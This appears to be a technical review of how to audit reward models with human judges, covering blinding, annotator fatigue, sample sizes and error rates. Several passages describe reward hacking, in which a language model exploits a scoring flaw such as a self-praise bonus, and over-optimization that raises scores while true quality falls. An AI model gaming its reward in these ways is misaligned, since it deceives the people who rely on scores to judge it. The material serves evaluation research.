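Hints about the reward model's choice are a bigger risk than position, because swapping the order of the answers cannot cancel a hint that stays with the model's preferred answer. Koo and colleagues added a false statement that 85% of people preferred one of the two answers, then moved the statement to the other answer. Participants followed it both times on 47% of pairs, compared with about 25% for random choice. When the statement was an irrelevant remark, such as a claim that one system likes to eat apples and oranges, they still chose that system's answer both times on 35% of pairs.

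A visible score could work the same way. If judges followed the score on a fifth of comparisons and otherwise judged normally, the disagreement rate for the bad model would fall from 26% to 20.8%. The auditor would then estimate the model's error rate at 1.3% instead of 10%.

Labels can also change what people prefer when the text stays the same. In *LLMAdBench*, people compared versions of an answer with an advertisement in one of four places. They preferred the advertisement late in the answer when it had no label, but at the very end when the same advertisement was labeled "Sponsored".

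The screen should show judges only the prompt and the two responses, not the scores, the reward model's choice, the names of the language models or other judges' votes. Less obvious clues include file names and one response loading before the other. A sequential test requires tracking the running count, which can be done by a program or by a person who has no contact with the judges.

Hiding models' names from judges is practical on a large scale. Chatbot Arena shows people the names of the two language models only after they vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million of these votes on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most people voted. Because voters didn't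 know the names, a change in the models' reputations can't explain the rise. An auditor who lets judges reject pairs as "both bad" should expect them to become stricter if the audit lasts for months.

A response can also reveal which model wrote it, for example by naming the company that made the model. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) shows the site's rules, which exclude a vote if a model's identity comes out during the conversation. An auditor could likewise drop such pairs and report how many. Editing out the identifying text would be riskier, because the judge would then see a different response from the one the reward model scored.

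Raters can still see length and formatting. Watts and colleagues found that people slightly favoured longer answers, and more so as the difference grew, up to about 100 words. Broukhim and colleagues found that length raised ratings more for text than for audio. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the reference preference is defined. Length and layout are part of the response if the reference is what users prefer when they see the response as displayed. If the reference is which response is more accurate, showing both as plain text could help. Testing whether plain text changes the disagreement rate by 3 points would take about 4,300 labels with formatting and another 4,300 without, so the auditor should use the definition to decide whether to remove formatting.

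### Checking that blinding worked

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, November 2026) reports unusually thorough checks. The team trained a reward model on experts' choices between crystals and used it to steer a program that designs new ones. A human rater, who was also one of the paper's authors, then compared designs from altered versions of the program with designs from the original, in 1,885 pairs across three evaluations. The software randomized which design appeared on each side and hid where each came from, and nobody looked at the results until all the votes were in.

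The rater gave the same answer both times on all 47 hidden repeats where neither answer was a tie. In the three evaluations, the rater chose one side 50.9%, 49.5% and 49.4% of the time. The 95% intervals extend 4 to 5 points either way, so these checks could easily have missed a bias of 2.5 points toward one side. Such a bias would hardly matter here because the sides were assigned at random. The rater's choices showed no detectable drift within each evaluation.

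These results show that the rater was consistent and had no strong bias toward either side of the screen, but they can't show that the rater was blind. An author acting as rater may know what the steered designs tend to look like, and could recognize them on either side and on every repeat.

A more direct check is to ask judges which response they think the reward model scored higher. Judges can be right more than half the time without a leak. In the noisy running example, judges agree with the good model on 77% of pairs, so a judge who always guesses the response they preferred will be right 77% of the time.

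The useful pairs are those where the judge's guess differs from their own choice. Without a hint, these guesses should usually be right no more than about half the time, though a judge who knows their own taste is unusual might do better. Around 30 of these pairs are enough to tell a 75% success rate from 50% at the usual error rates. The auditor should ask for guesses at the end of the session, because the question draws attention to the reward model. If the guesses are right too often, comparing them with response lengths would show whether judges are relying on a visible cue in the text or whether the auditor should look for a leak in the interface.

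## Evidence on annotator fatigue

Counterbalancing keeps judges' preference for one side of the screen from affecting an audit, but it can't correct for changes in the judges as they work. If they tire and make more mistakes, the disagreement rate rises even though the reward model hasn't changed.

In the running example, the auditor assumes 20% label noise and expects a disagreement rate of 23% for a good model and 26% for a bad one. If the noise is really 25%, the good model's rate is

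0.25 + 0.05 × (1 − 2 × 0.25) = 27.5%

which is above the rate that marks a bad model. The auditor would estimate the error rate at 12.5% instead of 5%, and the 1,749-pair plan would fail the good model almost every time. Even if the noise rose steadily from 20% to 25% during the audit, the plan would fail the good model about 70% of the time.

Fatigue can also make the auditor underestimate the reward model's error rate. If the auditor measures 25% noise in a pilot with tired judges, then runs the audit with fresh judges whose noise is 20%, the bad model's 26% disagreement rate gives an estimated error rate of 2%.

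No published study appears to have measured fatigue during a reward model audit, so the evidence comes from other kinds of labelling, and it conflicts.

### Large logs of crowd work

The most reassuring evidence is a log of nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) compared the workers' accuracy at the start and end of their time on a task, often weeks apart.

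| Task | Workers followed | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers moved by about 3 points on average, some up and some down, but the overall averages hardly changed.

However, someone who got worse every afternoon and recovered overnight would look stable in this analysis. It also covers only people who completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours. Only a quarter of the workers who described images and about one in twenty of the others did that many, so the analysis leaves out anyone who tired quickly and left. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues found that a stricter standard for accepting work didn't make people more careful,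 though weaker workers tended to leave.

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, studied annotation over hours of continuous work, which is closer to what an auditor needs to know. On a professional platform, 94 annotators gave about a million answers to questions about street scenes, such as whether an object was a human being. They contradicted the majority answer 4.2% of the time, more often at the start and end of a long stretch than in the middle. The published odds ratios imply that the odds of dissent were lowest after about 1.6 hours, at about 40% below their starting level, and returned to the starting level after about 3.2 hours.

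A second set of images, with 18 annotators, gives weaker evidence of fatigue. Dissent again seemed to rise with long hours, but the effect disappeared once Liao and colleagues accounted for differences between annotators. The people who worked the longest stretches may have disagreed more all along. Even in the first set, hours worked were much less useful for predicting dissent than the identity of the image or annotator.

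Agreement with the majority can also hide fatigue. In the first set, 80% of the answers were "no", so an exhausted annotator who clicked "no" every time would still have matched most of the majority answers.

### A small team whose agreement fell

The steepest decline comes from a much smaller project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Over seven batches of about 500 tweets each, kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60. With the five labels they used, these values correspond to two annotators agreeing on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

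Some signs point to fatigue. The annotators' runs of the same label grew longer in later batches, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, though the trend was weak for one annotator. A change in the mix of tweets could explain much of this increase, because even alert annotators would produce runs of about 1.6 if the tweets came in random order with the dataset's overall mix of labels. The annotators also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but the largest change in speed came well before the largest fall in agreement.

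The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last labels for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three annotators labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they took more than a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the longer gaps to university tests and deadlines, which coincided with the later batches.

Agreement could fall as the time between two people's labels grows for reasons other than fatigue. Their standards could drift apart in the meantime, or the long gaps could simply reflect the later batches, which also had low agreement. Annotators who labelled a tweet at the same time may have agreed more because they were sitting together and talking, although they couldn't see each other's labels. With only three annotators, a change in one person's habits could also produce much of the fall in kappa, which doesn't show whose labels were wrong.

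### Fatigue in paired judgments

In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 251 judges compared 1,999 pairs of opinion pieces and chose the one in each pair they thought a human had written. All the writers had access to a chatbot, but one in each pair had been warned about AI detection. Judges chose the unwarned writer's piece 45.87% of the time in the first third of their session, 45.74% in the second and 46.03% in the last.

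The test could hardly have detected fatigue, even though the result looks very stable. The judges completed only eight pairs each on average, and their choices were close to chance. If they had clicked at random on an extra tenth of the pairs in the last third, the rate would have risen only to about 46.3%. Judges completed only 76 of the 315 sessions, so many bored judges had probably left.

The text and audio experiment by Broukhim and colleagues resembles an audit more closely, because people compared chatbot responses. Each person judged 20 pairs, which took an average of about 26 minutes for text (79 seconds per pair) and 45 minutes for audio (136 seconds per pair). Average ratings did not drift in either format. People worked faster over time, which Broukhim and colleagues attribute to efficiency rather than less effort. That may be right, but a steady average doesn't show that the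 judgments stayed accurate, because someone who started rating at random around their usual level would produce the same average.

*Howzat?* (Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues, 2024) checked for boredom more directly. Programming teachers each compared 31 pairs of hints for students. The median time per pair fell from about 75 seconds on the first to 50 on the second, then gradually from about 40 to 20. The teachers showed no significant tendency to keep clicking one side, and the faster ones agreed with their colleagues as well as the slower ones did. Brown and colleagues conclude that the teachers were getting better at the task. The same hints also came up repeatedly, which would speed up later comparisons, so judges in an audit, who see new pairs, would probably speed up less.

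### Telling fatigue from other changes

Several other things can change a judge's answers over time, and each has a different remedy.

| Cause | Likely pattern |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Errors rise during a session and fall after a rest |
| Learning | Errors and time per pair fall early on, then level off |
| Boredom | Time per pair drops suddenly, or the judge keeps clicking one side |
| Changed standards | Choices are steady within a day but shift between days |

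Annotators can do their worst labelling at the start, while they are still learning the task. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) studied people who scored 100 translations in a row. Each score depended slightly on the previous one, so a translation got a lower score if it followed a bad one. Among good workers, this dependence fell by about two-thirds between the first and last third of the task. Learning could also explain the high dissent at the start of shifts in the image-labelling logs. The evidence that annotators do worse at the start is about as strong as the evidence that they do worse at the end.

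*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, shows a change in one annotator's standards between batches. The annotator called 5.6% of phrases from a group of recent papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so tiredness during a session is unlikely to explain the increase.

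*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they labeled more statements. They may have been tired, or the earlier statements may have changed what seemed offensive to them. Such drift should matter less in a forced choice between two responses, because a judge whose standards have shifted still has to choose the better one. It could matter more if the auditor lets judges answer "no preference" or "both bad".

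Working conditions probably explain much of the conflict between the studies. An annotator in the image-labelling logs made 40 decisions in under a minute, while a careful judge of long AI responses might need a whole day for the same number. Pay and screening also differed. Hata and colleagues studied people with approval ratings of at least 95%, on tasks priced to pay $6 an hour. Broukhim and colleagues paid $12 an hour and excluded the 12 of 106 participants who failed an attention check. Crowd workers can also stop when they feel tired, which is harder for employees with a fixed working day. Stable results from screened crowd workers may therefore not carry over to a salaried team.

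### The rater-state hypothesis

Stress might change what raters prefer as well as how often they make mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained strain could start to favour different responses, such as those that offer strong emotional validation early on. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels would not average out the shift.

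This hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out predictions and a plan for testing them, but report no measurements of raters. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who review harmful content, and much less from people who rank responses. One worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said they had to walk away from the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech, but could "just keep going" on other tasks.

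If the hypothesis is true, an audit could easily miss the problem, because a reward model trained on strained raters' choices would agree with judges who work under the same strain. An auditor could check for this by having rested judges from a different workforce label a random sample of the same pairs.

### Why random order helps a fixed audit more

If the auditor puts all the medical prompts last, tired judges will make the reward model look worse at medicine. Random order prevents this by spreading each kind of pair across the session. As *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* points out, drift in the judgments then shifts all groups alike, so it distorts comparisons between groups less than absolute rates. An audit needs an absolute rate, so the auditor also has to know how noisy the judgments are on average.

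For a fixed-size audit, the auditor only needs to know the judges' average noise rate. Suppose judges need time to learn the task, so their noise is 25% on the first 350 of the 1,749 pairs and 18.75% on the rest. The average is 20%, as the auditor assumed, so the good model's expected disagreement rate over the whole audit is still 23% and the false-alarm risk stays at about 5%.

A sequential test can stop before the average noise settles at 20%. Over the first 350 pairs, the good model has a disagreement rate of 27.5%, which makes it look like a bad model. Under a normal approximation, Wald's test would fail the good model about a third of the time. If judges instead start fresh and tire later, bad models benefit. With 15% noise on the first 350 pairs and 21.25% afterwards, the bad model starts with a disagreement rate of 22%, below the 23% expected from a good one.

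Shuffling the pairs doesn't solve this, because the first labels still come from people who have just started. The auditor can reduce the problem by giving judges practice pairs that don't count, then updating the test only when a whole group of judges has finished a session. Each update then contains the same proportions of early and late labels, though changes from one day to the next would remain.

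### Planning the sessions

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese benchmark for reward models, gives a realistic work rate. Its 29 professional annotators each had eight hours of annotation time a day and completed about 40 three-way comparisons, or one every 12 minutes. They could look up facts. Each comparison ranks up to three pairs, but the pairs are not independent. If each pair in an audit also took 12 minutes, one person would need about 44 working days to produce 1,749 labels, and a team of 29 would need about a day and a half.

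At 79 seconds per pair, the same labels would take only 38 hours, but fast judges may not read everything. The programming teachers took about 46 seconds to compare two hints totaling 500 words, which would take about two minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Skimming may be enough to judge whether a hint is too long, but it's a poor way to find a factual error.

None of these studies shows how long a session should be. A cap of about 20 text pairs, or half an hour, seems a sensible starting point, since ratings didn't drift over that length in the text and audio experiment. If each judge does only one session, a cap also reduces the effect of individual habits. If the correlation between one judge's results is 0.05, cutting each judge's load from 35 pairs to 20 reduces the labels needed from about 4,720 to about 3,410, but raises the number of judges needed from 135 to 171.

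There is less evidence for breaks. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) gave crowd workers a short game, a comic or no break, with 30 workers for each combination of break and task. Both breaks kept people working longer when they were rating Wikipedia articles. Only the comic did so when they were matching database entries, and the game led people to quit a fast image task. Accuracy did not change significantly, though the study could have missed a modest improvement with groups this small. Breaks could even make an audit worse by keeping tired judges working, so they shouldn't replace a cap.

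Each judge should also get a separate random order. Mathur and colleagues found that averaging 15 people's scores did not remove the previous translation's influence on each score, because everyone had seen the translations in the same order. With separate orders, this influence becomes independent noise, which averaging reduces.

If the auditor hides ten easy items with known answers throughout a session, a judge who clicks at random will get at least three wrong about 95% of the time. A careful judge who gets 5% of such items wrong will miss that many only about 1% of the time. But detecting a rise in noise from 20% to 25% would take about 590 items as hard as ordinary pairs, even if the auditor already knew the starting rate.

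Hidden repeats have the same limitation. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the two annotators gave the same label again on 61 and 67 of 80 repeats, and the margin of error on each rate is roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. These checks also take up annotators' time. The translation tasks studied by Mathur and colleagues used 30 of every 100 items for repeats, deliberately damaged translations and human reference translations. An audit with the same proportion of checks would need about 2,500 judgments to get 1,749 usable labels.

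For a cheaper check, the auditor can use the audit's own labels to compare how often the reward model disagrees with judges in the first and second halves of their sessions. If pairs are in random order, the model's error rate should be about the same in both halves, so a clear difference in disagreement suggests that the judges changed. If noise rises from 20% in the first half to 25% in the second, the good model's disagreement rate rises from 23% to 27.5%. With 1,749 labels, the auditor has about a 70% chance of detecting this rise at the 5% significance level. This check can't detect a change that affects the whole session equally.

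Labelling every pair twice deals with fatigue better than any of these checks, as long as the judges' mistakes are independent. If noise is 20% in one half of the audit and 25% in the other, the agreement between judges gives a pooled noise estimate of 22.4%. Using this estimate, the auditor would put the good model's error rate at 5.2%, which is almost exactly right.

Separate noise estimates for each block of pairs are less useful. If the auditor divides the 925 pairs of the double-labelled plan into four blocks, each estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points, as large as the rise in question. In a fixed audit, the auditor can use the blocks to look for a sudden collapse and the pooled estimate to correct the error rate. A sequential test requires an accurate noise estimate for each block as it runs, so the auditor would need a much larger pilot with the same judges and session length.

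## The statistical power of published human checks

Papers on reward models sometimes include a small human check to support one step of a larger study. Five such checks, from four papers, show how much a sample of a given size can establish. None was meant to audit a reward model's error rate.

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, ranked reward models by their scores on RewardBench, so they needed to know whether the benchmark's labels were right. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* used people to check whether training on its reward had improved a language model. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward hacking, in which a language model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the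 scoring. They ran two checks. The first tested whether people could see the exploit in the responses, and the second tested whether an AI judge scored responses as people do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* checked the descriptions that AI models had written for its training data.

| Check | Items | Selection | Judges | Blinding and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrabian and colleagues | 50 RewardBench tasks | From the tasks that their ten best models most often got wrong | Three senior PhD students per task | Not reported |
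| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* | 150 pairs of responses | 50 prompts from each of three benchmarks | Three non-experts | Models hidden, order random |
| Wang and colleagues, visibility of the exploit | 120 responses | Ten from each of three periods in four training runs | Five of the authors | Period and reward hidden, responses shuffled |
| Wang and colleagues, AI judge's scores | 24 training steps | Random | Two of the authors | Not reported |
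| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 500 items | Random | Human annotators | Annotators saw the AI's answer |

The intervals and sample sizes below are calculated from the published counts.

### Fifty tasks that good models got wrong

Ahrabian and colleagues took the majority vote of three annotators on each of 50 tasks and reported 98% agreement. They don't say what was compared, but the majority probably matched the benchmark's label on 49 tasks. If so, the exact 95% interval for the share of wrong labels runs from 0.1% to 10.6%.

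A one-sided test at the 5% level narrowly rules out a 10% rate of wrong labels, because that rate would produce at most one disagreement only 3.4% of the time. The test doesn't rule out a 5% rate, which would produce at most one disagreement 28% of the time. Ruling out a 5% rate would have required at most one disagreement in 93 tasks.

The 50 tasks were not a random sample of the benchmark, but the selection suits the purpose. Good models appear to fail when a label is wrong, so wrong labels should be more common among the tasks that good models "got wrong" than elsewhere. The best model in the study scored 88.1%, so it failed roughly 355 of the 2,985 tasks. If 10.6% of those had wrong labels, that would be about 38 tasks, or 1.3% of the benchmark. Label errors on this scale would not overturn the paper's main finding that choosing a different base model of similar size improves the score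 by 3% to 14%.

If the benchmark marks a polished but wrong answer as the better one and the reward models also score it higher, the task counts as a success and is unlikely to enter the sample, so this check would miss the error. The 50 tasks also can't be used to estimate how often the reward models are wrong in general, because Ahrabian and colleagues picked tasks that the models had failed.

The 98% agreement is also very high for human labels. If each annotator had 20% label noise and erred independently, the majority would match a perfect set of labels on at least 49 of 50 tasks only 2.8% of the time. With 10% noise, the figure would be 59%. Low noise is plausible here, because many RewardBench tasks involve code or mathematics and have a right answer. But the paper doesn't say whether the annotators could see which response the benchmark preferred. If they could, the agreement would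 be much weaker evidence.

### A trained model against its base

Each of the 150 pairs in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* compares a response from a small language model with one from the same model after training. The training reward combined an AI judge's scores with automatic checks of things like length and format. A majority of the human raters preferred the trained model in 76 pairs and the base model in 13, and called 61 ties.

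Excluding ties, people chose the trained model in 76 of 89 pairs, or 85%, with a 95% interval from 76% to 92%. If people had no preference between the models, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion such checks. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the share to 71%, with an interval from 66% to 76%. Both intervals are well above 50%, so the check clearly separates the two models.

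The sample was much larger than necessary to detect a preference this strong. The next table gives the number of pairs needed for a 90% chance of detecting a preference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level and assuming the same share of ties.

| True share preferring the trained model, ties excluded | Decided pairs needed | All pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 17 | 29 |
| 67% | 87 | 147 |
| 60% | 259 | 437 |
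| 55% | 1,047 | 1,765 |

With 150 pairs, the study could reliably detect a preference of about two to one. It would probably have missed a modest improvement, so a null result would have been only weak evidence against one.

The three annotators called 58, 51 and 70 ties, but each preferred the trained model in 83% to 85% of their remaining pairs. That fits the idea that judges have different thresholds for calling a tie but see much the same differences.

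The interval accounts for chance in which prompts were sampled, but not for the choice of annotators. The researchers recruited all three volunteers internally, and a different three might have other preferences. Four AI judges reached a similar majority result, with 95 wins, 20 losses and 35 ties. Similar totals don't show that the annotators and the AI judges agreed on individual pairs, which someone would need to know before replacing one with the other.

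The check also doesn't measure the reward's error rate, because the paper doesn't report how the reward ranked these 150 pairs. Training pushes a model towards high-scoring responses, so the reward probably scored the trained model's response higher in most pairs. If it did so in every pair, it would contradict the human majority on 13 of the 89 decided pairs, an error rate of 15% (interval 8% to 24%). Scoring the 300 responses with the reward would replace this guess with a measured one without more human labels.

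### Why agreement among authors is not accuracy

Wang and colleagues caused reward hacking on purpose. They added a bonus to an AI judge's score whenever a response used a particular shortcut, such as praising itself, and the language model learned to exploit the bonus during training. Automatic rules marked the start of the hacking as the point where the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the shortcut appeared in a minimum share of high-scoring responses, set between 15% and 30%.

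Five authors then rated the shortcut in 120 responses as absent, weak or dominant. They could not see when in training a response came from. They expected the shortcut to become more common over time, so if they had known, they could easily have rated later responses more severely.

All five authors gave the same rating to 85 of the 120 responses (71%, interval 62% to 79%). On 34 of the other 35, their ratings differed by only one level. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.897. This is good evidence that they applied the scale in the same way.

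The five raters could all have made the same mistake, because they had worked on the same project, read the same definitions and practised on the same examples. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that their ratings were right. If their shared definition led to the wrong rating for 24 of the 120 responses, all five could still agree on those 24. Every agreement statistic would then be as high as before, though at least a fifth of the ratings would be wrong.

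Measuring the ratings' accuracy requires comparing them with something outside the group. The audit had one possible comparison, because it included 40 responses from before the estimated start of hacking and 40 from after it. Samples of that size have about a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the shortcut from 10% of responses to 41%. Wang and colleagues report only how well the authors agreed with one another, not how their ratings differed between the two periods.

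The sample is too small to show when hacking began in a single training run. If none of the ten responses from one period contained the shortcut, its true rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence, which is toward the top of the 15% to 30% range that the automatic rules use. Telling 15% from 30% takes about 62 responses at the running example's risks of error. However, the study was designed to test whether people could apply the scale consistently, and 120 responses were enough for that.

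For the second check, two authors scored responses from 24 training steps under the same instructions as the AI judge. The mean absolute difference between the human and AI scores was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The direction of the differences matters because the study uses the AI judge to show that quality stalls or falls while the hacked reward rises. A judge that is always slightly generous would do no harm, but one that becomes more generous during training could hide a decline. If the differences are roughly normal and centred on zero, an average absolute difference of 0.095 implies a standard deviation of about 0.12. Treating each step as one measurement, 24 steps would then reliably detect an overall bias of about 0.08. The steps came from several training runs, so there are too few in any one run to show a gradual drift. The two authors also split the work between them, so the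 check can't show how much they would have disagreed.

### Checks of preference data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* has the largest random sample of the five. It collected 40 million preference pairs and used AI models to label part of the collection. Human annotators checked the labels on 500 random items and accepted 96.2% of the task types (interval 94.1% to 97.7%), 90.6% of the ratings for how controversial a preference was, and 87.4% of the judgments about whether a preference was objective (interval 84.2% to 90.2%).

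Five hundred random items are more than twice the 233 in the running example's fixed plan, but these annotators were checking descriptions, not preferences. An AI model can correctly describe a pair as an objective coding question even when the data marks the wrong program as better. The annotators also saw the AI's answer before judging it, which makes a plausible mistake easier to accept than if they had answered first.

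A second comparison in the paper does concern preferences. The researchers used several methods to relabel pairs that people had already verified, and measured how often each method reproduced the original label. On objective preferences, AI models alone matched the original label 75% of the time, and people without AI tools matched it 81% of the time. People and AI together reached 87%, or 93% when the AI also saw similar pairs with human labels.

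The paper doesn't give sample sizes for these rates, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. If each method had labelled a separate sample, distinguishing 81% from 87% would take about 780 pairs per method. It would take fewer if all the methods labelled the same pairs and their results were correlated.

The bigger difficulty is that agreement with the original labels may not reflect accuracy. Those labels came from annotators who followed detailed guidelines and could use search engines and AI models. A method that resembles this process should agree with them more often, whether or not it is more accurate. People working without AI tools may have been wrong on only some of the 19% where they differed from these labels, and the original annotators may have been wrong on others.

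Another experiment in the paper tested human labels by their effect on a reward model. The same annotators labeled three comparable sets of pairs, with more help on each successive set, and a separate reward model was then trained on each set.

| Help for the annotators | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
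| AI-written descriptions added | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full guidelines, search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, the researchers had trained reward models on each of the three sets and found that the scores differed by at most 0.6 points, which roughly indicates how much the choice of set could matter. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labels is within that range, so it may be due only to the choice of set, while the 3.2-point gain is well outside it. A human audit can likewise measure how much its result varies when nothing important has changed.

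### Size and purpose

In these five checks, the number of items was often less of a problem than what people judged. The comparison of two language models had about five times as many pairs as its result required, and the 500-item check was large enough to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one. But none of the five compared human choices with a reward model's rankings on a random sample of the pairs it would score in use, so even a much larger version of any of them would leave the reward model's error rate unknown.

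None of the descriptions of these checks includes an advance calculation of how many items were needed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* acknowledges that its check is "not intended as a statistically powered human evaluation". Such a calculation would have taken little work. Someone who wanted to detect a 60% preference and expected 41% ties would have planned for 437 pairs. A null result would then have been evidence that any difference was small.

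Five checks from four papers can't show how common these problems are in the field. Larger blinded checks exist, including the one by Okabe and colleagues on crystal designs.

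## Whether pairwise error rates predict training results

Even an exact error rate would not be enough to predict how good a language model will be after training on the reward model's scores. Two reward models with the same error rate can give very different results, because training pushes the language model towards the responses that score highest, and mistakes about those responses matter most.

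Policy regret is the true reward lost by training a model, called the policy, on an imperfect reward instead of the true one. If training on the true reward would raise the policy's average quality from 2.0 to 3.0, but training on the reward model raises it only to 2.6, the regret is 0.4, or 40% of the possible gain. Regret can exceed 100% if training makes the policy worse than it was at the start. This can happen in reward over-optimization, when the policy learns to produce bad responses that score well, so its score keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls.

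### A controlled study of accuracy and regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) simulated true human preferences in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, because nobody can train a model on them directly. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the "true" reward and the others as imperfect copies of it. They then optimized a language model against each reward, using best-of-N sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

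Reward models with higher accuracy (1 − ε) generally led to less regret. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they match, was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could behave very differently. Under best-of-N sampling, a group with roughly 70% to 80% accuracy caused hardly any over-optimization when one reward model served as the true reward, but nearly all the models in a similar group caused over-optimization when a different one did.

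The choice of test pairs also mattered:

- **Prompts.** With best-of-N sampling, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with regret on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on code prompts. With PPO, matching the topics did not reliably help, but rewriting more of the test prompts steadily weakened the correlation.
- **Response rank.** Accuracy predicted best-of-N results best when the test pairs set an average response against a poor one. For PPO, the most useful pairs set a good response against an average one.
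- **Responses per prompt.** Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the number of simulated human comparisons was held fixed, extra responses still helped with best-of-N sampling but not with PPO.

Wen and colleagues also considered an ideal case in which the score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Their model implies that best-of-N sampling then achieves a fraction cos(πε) of the possible gain, where ε is the pairwise error rate. That is 99% at a 5% error rate, 95% at 10% and 81% at 20% (calculated from the formula). If real errors were like this, the good and bad models in the running example would be almost equally useful.

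Their results included outliers that this model doesn't explain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) offers a possible reason. Independent errors without extreme values should not cause over-optimization, but a reward model's errors may depend on the quality of the response.

### Accuracy as a filter

The best evidence that average accuracy is still useful comes from RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven benchmarks. The models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. Someone choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling can therefore use accuracy to rule out most of the poor ones.

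Accuracy predicted PPO results much less well. In training runs with 17 reward models, those with low scores tended to give worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some high-scoring reward models gave poor results when they and the language model being trained started from different fine-tuned versions of the same base model, or when their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good PPO results. They reported the best checkpoint (saved version) from each setup, which would hide any later collapse.

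*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on two reward models with nearly the same accuracy. RRM-32B scored 88.5% on RewardBench 2 and Qwen3-14B scored 87.9%, and they were also within a point on two other benchmarks. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B as the reward model kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. At the running example's risks, an audit would need about 25,000 perfectly labelled pairs to tell their RewardBench 2 error rates of 11.5% and 12.1% apart, and it would rank RRM-32B higher.

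Both reward models write a justification before choosing, and Lai and colleagues think the justifications explain the difference. For example, a reward model might correctly prefer a comforting reply but give the reply's bullet points as the reason, and training could then exploit the bullet points. On RewardBench 2, an AI judge found that the reasons did not match the reference explanation in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. The comparison covers only two reward models, so something else could have caused the collapse.

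### A small error rate that does great harm

Suppose 1% of a language model's responses are bad but get the top score, and the reward model ranks all other pairs correctly. If it picks the best of 64 responses, it will choose a bad one whenever at least one is present. The chance is

1 − 0.99^64 = 47%

A random pair contains exactly one bad response 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 2% of the time, so the reward model's error rate on random pairs is about 2%. The model would almost certainly pass the 233-pair plan. Even if it also made errors on 3% of the other pairs, its overall error rate would be 4.9%, which is still acceptable in the running example.

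The auditor can find the problem by comparing the top-scoring response in each set of 64 with a random other response from the same set. The reward model is wrong on about 47% of these pairs, so five perfectly labelled pairs would include at least one of these errors 96% of the time. With 20% label noise, about 28 pairs would be enough to distinguish a 47% error rate from a 5% one.

Reinforcement learning can magnify the same mistake. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formula for the ideal result of training, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the bad responses score 5β higher than all the others, their share rises from 1% to 60%.

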